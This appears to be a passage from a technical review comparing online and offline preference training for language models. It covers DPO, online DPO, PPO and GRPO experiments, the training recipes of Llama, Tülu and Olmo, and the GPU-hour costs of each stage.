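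### Three differences in one comparison

These experiments changed three things at once: whether the responses were newly generated or fixed, whether the reward model was explicit or implicit, and whether the update used RL or a closed-form loss. Any of the three could explain a lead for PPO.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to keep the update the same. The offline policies trained on stored pairs of responses, while the online policies generated two new responses to each prompt and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs chose the better one. An 11-billion-parameter model, instead of human judges, labeled the stored pairs and scored the final policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

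On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers tried several settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. The RL update cannot explain it either, because neither version used one.

### Keeping the loss and sampling again

Iterative DPO trains on a full set of pairs before generating and labeling new ones, while online DPO generates and labels new pairs for every update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online version that generates several responses to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

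Online DPO brings back much of what DPO removed, including the reward model and usually a generation engine that receives new weights during training. It still avoids PPO's value model, so its models take up about as much memory as GRPO's. But it may generate eight responses and train on only two, while GRPO learns from all eight.

A compromise that uses fewer resources is to generate one batch of the policy's own responses before training and mix it with existing pairs, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes. The reward model or human judge then labels only that batch and is not needed during training.

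Fresh pairs can expose mistakes that stored comparisons miss, because they show which responses the current policy confuses. But the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training is still limited by what the policy produces. If the policy never writes a correct solution to a problem, comparing its attempts can't supply one.

### How often are fresh samples needed?

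Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the GPUs generating responses received new weights. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary user requests, with a reward model choosing the best and worst responses, and separately on math problems with an automatic answer check. For each task, the DPO runs used the same loss and source of rewards, and differed only in how recent the weights used to generate the responses were.

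In the table, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat responses as judged by GPT-4o, and the MATH-500 score is the percentage of math problems solved.

| Method | Updates between weight transfers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | No transfers | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
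| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 | Not reported |
| Online DPO | 1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Occasional refreshing brought most of the gain. On math, a transfer every 100 updates worked as well as one after every update. On chat, a transfer every 10 updates did nearly as well as fully online training, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. With an older GPT-4 judge, the Arena-Hard scores were also close (59.4 against 60.1).

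Semi-online training reduces waiting because the system can generate the responses for 10 or 100 updates in parallel, though the policy still has to generate the same number of responses. Over 1,500 updates, transferring the weights every 10 updates requires 150 transfers instead of 1,500.

Online DPO and GRPO also scored similarly, with GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard and slightly behind on the other two tests. This suggests that fresh data matters more than the choice between an RL update and a closed-form one. Li's comparison of DPO with a GRPO variant can't separate the effects of these two factors, because it changed both the freshness of the data and the update.

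DPO was not reliably stable even with fresh data. Lanchantin and colleagues report that training often diverged suddenly, though less often when they raised a small constant that limits how much the Adam optimizer amplifies tiny gradients. On math, freezing the reference model increased the risk that responses would become very short and performance would fall. On chat, responses got longer, partly because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

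These results are much better for DPO than Xu and colleagues' results on code, where iterative DPO did worse than the fine-tuned model. The difference may come from how each group handled problems the policy couldn't solve. Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which reintroduced off-policy text, while Lanchantin and colleagues skipped those problems. No experiment has tested this explanation.

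### Why would fresh samples help?

RL's advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same human comparisons as DPO, so sampling new responses and scoring them with it adds no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with perfect optimization, the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can express the optimum.

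One explanation is that a fixed dataset doesn't cover every response, so DPO can raise the probability of responses nobody compared. Online methods can correct this during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that with large enough batches, each update brings the policy closer to the target. The next batch then covers the target's responses better, and the next error is smaller. A method that samples only from the starting model needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

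Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage alone was enough. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. The policy trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. The responses and labels were identical, so the order must have mattered. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the evidence that online preference losses tolerate slightly stale data.

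Using better responses did not close the gap between online and offline training either. When Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy, offline training on those pairs barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. Larger policies narrowed the gap, but slowly.

They also found that ranking responses and writing them are different skills. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

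Swamy and colleagues propose that online training helps when judging a response is easier than generating one. For example, judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while generating one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. If the reward model learns a simple rule for judging, RL has to search only the policies that are best under simple rules, whereas DPO has to search all possible policies. This resembles the earlier argument by Shi and colleagues that a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

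One experiment compared online and offline training on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss for both. For the online runs, a Pythia policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same with less preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

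Several results supported their explanation over others. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, so the benefit of online training did not come simply from more samples. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies used as implicit reward models. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy.

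If this explanation is right, the online advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. Online training added at most about one percentage point when the summaries were only two words long, and nothing when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge would have to know in advance.

Both tests came out as predicted, but they don't rule out other explanations. Two-word summaries also leave the policy less room to produce text the data don't cover. In the second test, the reward model may have provided little useful training signal, because it can't learn the wording of reference summaries it has never seen.

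### Can fixed data be enough?

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with the KTO paper, argues that offline training can match online training if the data are good and the loss is changed. It accepts that online methods have generally performed better, though they take more computing and time and are less stable. In its tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct, online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of the offline versions. Both versions used the same prompts and reward model, but the offline responses came from other models.

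They then made two changes to each loss. They regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, and they ignored the gradient from any token whose probability ratio between the two models fell outside a range of about 0.22 to 4.48. With these changes, the offline versions matched the online ones on AlpacaEval 2. For GRPO, offline training without these changes was more than 12 times as fast as online training. The changes roughly doubled the offline training time, but offline training was still over six times as fast as online training.

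In a math test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generated data once every 64 steps, producing 64 times as much each time. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse, but the modified version solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as fully online GRPO. Replacing the reference model at every step made the reward collapse, while replacing it every 12 to 24 steps kept training stable. Because the test still used new samples from the policy, it shows only that sampling can be infrequent.

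Liu and colleagues justify the changes with the idea from prospect theory that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. But they assumed that people perceive a model's responses this way and didn't measure it. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and Xu and colleagues had already found that a moving reference model helped PPO. The gain may therefore have more to do with optimization than with human perception.

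The method's results also depend on the training data. They were significantly worse with the quarter of responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, where tokens had a typical probability below about 70%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works best on responses close to the starting model's own. Liu and colleagues report the match with online training as an observed pattern and don't claim that it is guaranteed.

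At certain points in training, some developers may also get better results by training on other models' responses than on the model's own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that the better source depends on how far the model's preference training has progressed, and that generating on-policy data for every model is a major expense.

The disagreement matters most for agents, whose attempts at a task can be long and expensive. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage for agents because long tasks require more planning. *OffSeeker* (2026) instead uses offline DPO to train an agent for in-depth research, avoiding the cost of online RL. The fine-tuned starting model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs in total. These pairs stay fixed during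 training, but they come from the starting model, a choice that Tang and colleagues' results would support.

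## Which method do developers use, and for what?

Most developers who publish their recipes now use RL, mainly for tasks whose answers a program can check. Many also keep a DPO stage for style and helpfulness. In 2024, Meta trained its largest open models with DPO and no RL.

### When DPO replaced RL

DPO took a few months to catch on after its publication in May 2023. According to Lambert, developers first had to find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β showed in October 2023 that the method worked, and developers later used it to train Tülu 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B.

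Meta chose DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta wanted a simple procedure because RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta also tried PPO and other on-policy methods, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

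Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds rather than on one fixed dataset. After each round, people compared responses from two different recent models, and Meta then used DPO to train mainly on the newest comparisons. Meta also used a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses to each prompt for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. The models still generated a lot of text, but between training runs, so no update had to wait for it.

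Meta's researchers made two changes to stabilize DPO. They excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the loss. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would otherwise push their probabilities up and down at once. The researchers suspected that this conflict made some models repeat text at the end of a response or stop abruptly. They also added a fine-tuning term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep its probability from falling.

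*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), brought RL back as the final stage, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This stage is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response. The return to sampling also brought back the engineering problem of transferring weights, and the paper's acknowledgements thank the vLLM team for help debugging those transfers during RLVR.

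Ai2 used the same three stages in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For the last stage, it trained the 7B and 13B models with PPO. It later trained the 32B model with GRPO, and so no longer needed a reward model.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Meta changed its approach with Llama 4 in April 2025. It ran a light round of fine-tuning, then online RL, then a light round of DPO to address remaining problems in response quality. Meta explained that too much fine-tuning or DPO could restrict the policy's exploration during RL.

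DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. It used rule-based checks to reward math and code answers, because a policy can learn to exploit a learned reward model during a long run. The 2025 reports on Qwen3 and Kimi K2 also describe RL for both checkable tasks and general requests, without a DPO stage. Nvidia had moved to RL for both purposes by December 2025, when it released Nemotron 3 Nano.

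*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public recipe, stage by stage. Ai2 released "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly. It trained both types with fine-tuning, DPO and RL.

The Think models' DPO stage used up to 200,000 of the pairs mentioned earlier, in which a strong Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a far weaker one wrote the rejected response. The researchers wanted a large contrast because training the model to imitate good responses had stopped helping. Fine-tuning a 7B development model on the preferred responses alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while running DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

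The RL stage used about 105,000 prompts. Programs compared math answers with the correct ones, ran code against tests and checked whether responses followed instructions. For general chat, a language model scored the responses. The table shows the 32B models' scores after each stage. AIME 2025 tests math, IFBench tests whether models follow unfamiliar kinds of precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 tests chat.

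| Model | Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Think | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Think | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Instruct | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | Not reported |
| Instruct | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | Not reported |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | Not reported |

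DPO produced most of the improvement in chat, and RL then reversed some of it while raising scores on checkable tasks. The longer RL run lowered the Think model's AlpacaEval score to its pre-DPO level. The 7B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score also fell slightly during RL, but the 7B Think model's rose by 1.5 points.

Switzerland's Apertus project uses the opposite order, applying DPO after RL to improve truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The 70B model first trains on a static set of pairs. Both it and the 8B model then go through online DPO, which keeps the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data but discards the stored responses.

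Phoenix-VL 1.5, a model that handles both images and text, also uses online DPO as an extra alignment step. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates the probability that one response beats the other, and a loss that weights each possible order by its probability. If the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, the loss is lowest at a scaled margin of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Training therefore stops widening the margin of a nearly tied pair while it is still small, unlike in ordinary DPO.

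*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a simpler use of DPO, directly after fine-tuning and without a reward model. The developers saved the model every 100 updates and averaged the 16 saved versions in various ways to produce the final one.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses GRPO with an open reward model, rather than DPO, for open-ended quality, so that the reward applies to the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset. The prompts come from Anthropic's dialogue data, but training ignores its preference labels. This is nearly the original form of RLHF, but without new human judgments or a value model.

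### GPU-hours for DPO and RL

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) published the GPU-hours for every stage of Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. The table covers only the final runs, all on H100s.

| Model | DPO | RL: generation | RL: training | Total RL relative to DPO | Tokens used in RL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,305 | 472 | 17 times | 0.68 billion |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 times | 0.56 billion |
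| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 times | 8.7 billion |
| 32B Think | 661 | 68,500 | 27,400 | 145 times | 18.7 billion |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, DPO for the 32B Think model cost about $1,300 and RL about $192,000.

The ratio varies so much mainly because the RL runs processed very different amounts of text. The 32B Think model's RL stage used 33 times as many training tokens as the 32B Instruct model's, because its responses were longer and it trained for more steps. The Think run took about 5 GPU-hours per million of these tokens and the Instruct run about 10, so the Think run used more compute overall because it processed more tokens.

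A short RL run can take much less compute than supervised fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose released RL run lasted 40 steps and took 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning.

GPU-hours also include time when hardware is idle. Olmo 3's training GPUs were idle for about 75% of the RL stage while they waited for responses. For the 32B Instruct model, generation and training took the same number of GPU-hours, but generation used 4.7 times as much energy.

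The RL column includes the compute used to generate responses, but the DPO column leaves out the compute used to write the preference pairs. Ai2 used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips to produce synthetic data for all three stages and to filter RL prompts. Morrison and colleagues don't break this total down by stage, and the AMD hours aren't directly comparable with H100 hours.

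Counting failed runs and experiments also changes the ratio. Across all four models, the final RL runs took 59 times as many GPU-hours as the final DPO runs. With development included, the ratio falls to 21, with 1.41 million GPU-hours for RL and 67,000 for DPO. Developers experiment more when runs take less compute. Ai2 used 34 GPU-hours on DPO development for every hour of final DPO training, compared with 11 for RL.

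Even these unusually open accounts don't quite match. Ettinger and colleagues report about five days of RL for the first 32B Think model, then another 21 days on 224 GPUs for its successor. Those 21 days alone come to about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that Morrison and colleagues give for the whole stage.

### Why developers pay for generation again

Checkable rewards avoid several problems that made RLHF unattractive. A program that compares a math answer with the correct one replaces both the human comparisons and the reward model. The policy also has fewer flaws to exploit, although weak tests can still reward bad code. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and saw no overoptimization or instability as a result.

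Without that penalty, GRPO needs only the policy. Training then takes as much memory as DPO with stored log-probabilities, plus 14 GB for each copy of a 7B policy that generates text. So RLVR in its simplest form solves much of the memory problem, but generation remains the bottleneck. In a typical Olmo 3 run, training took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each step.

Generating more responses also gives the policy more to learn from. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a problem if every response gets the same reward, because the advantages are all zero. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has an 8% chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. As the policy improves, it begins to solve some problems that were once too hard, so their responses get different rewards and it can learn from them.

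This helps explain why longer RL runs can keep improving a model. The first 32B Think model trained for 750 RL steps and its successor for 2,300, and scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of compute. DPO did not keep improving with more preference pairs. The researchers had to tune the dataset size, and stopping early was important.

Fixed preference pairs also provide little information about long reasoning. Olmo 3's reasoning responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during RL, and a single preference label doesn't show which of those tokens made one response better. A correctness reward has the same limitation, but RL can apply it to many attempts by the current policy.

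Still, Olmo 3's fixed pairs improved reasoning. The table compares four versions of the 7B Think model. Any version trained with RL received 1,000 steps of it. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, and the average covers ten tests.

| Training | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 62.7 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning and RL | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO and RL | 64.2 | 74.1 |

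DPO did as well as this amount of RL, and combining the two did best. The argument for using RL on reasoning tasks is therefore more that it keeps adding to DPO's gains than that DPO fails on those tasks.

### Why DPO stayed in use

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is friendly, so developers need preference judgments. Preference pairs also let developers control style through the data. Ettinger and colleagues found that their preferred responses were usually much longer than the rejected ones, which taught models to be wordy. For the Instruct models' chat data, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

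Low cost matters most to developers with small budgets. *GAW-PO* reports that one full preference-training run of Olmo 3 7B, on about 209,000 pairs of limited length, took roughly 40 GPU-hours, or $80 at the price above. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO and similar methods on synthetic preferences, and thinks the most important effect of these methods is making experimentation more accessible.

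Online DPO loses part of this saving. Apertus used 24 machines for its 8B model, eight of them only to judge responses, and 144 for its 70B model, with 16 for judging.

### What developers don't publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable recipes for their leading closed models, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' training uses a closed-form loss, or how its cost compares with RL's.

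The public evidence also depends heavily on one institute, Ai2, which developed Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5 and the GAW-PO experiments both reuse Ai2's preference data. These projects agree on a role for DPO partly because they share data and methods.
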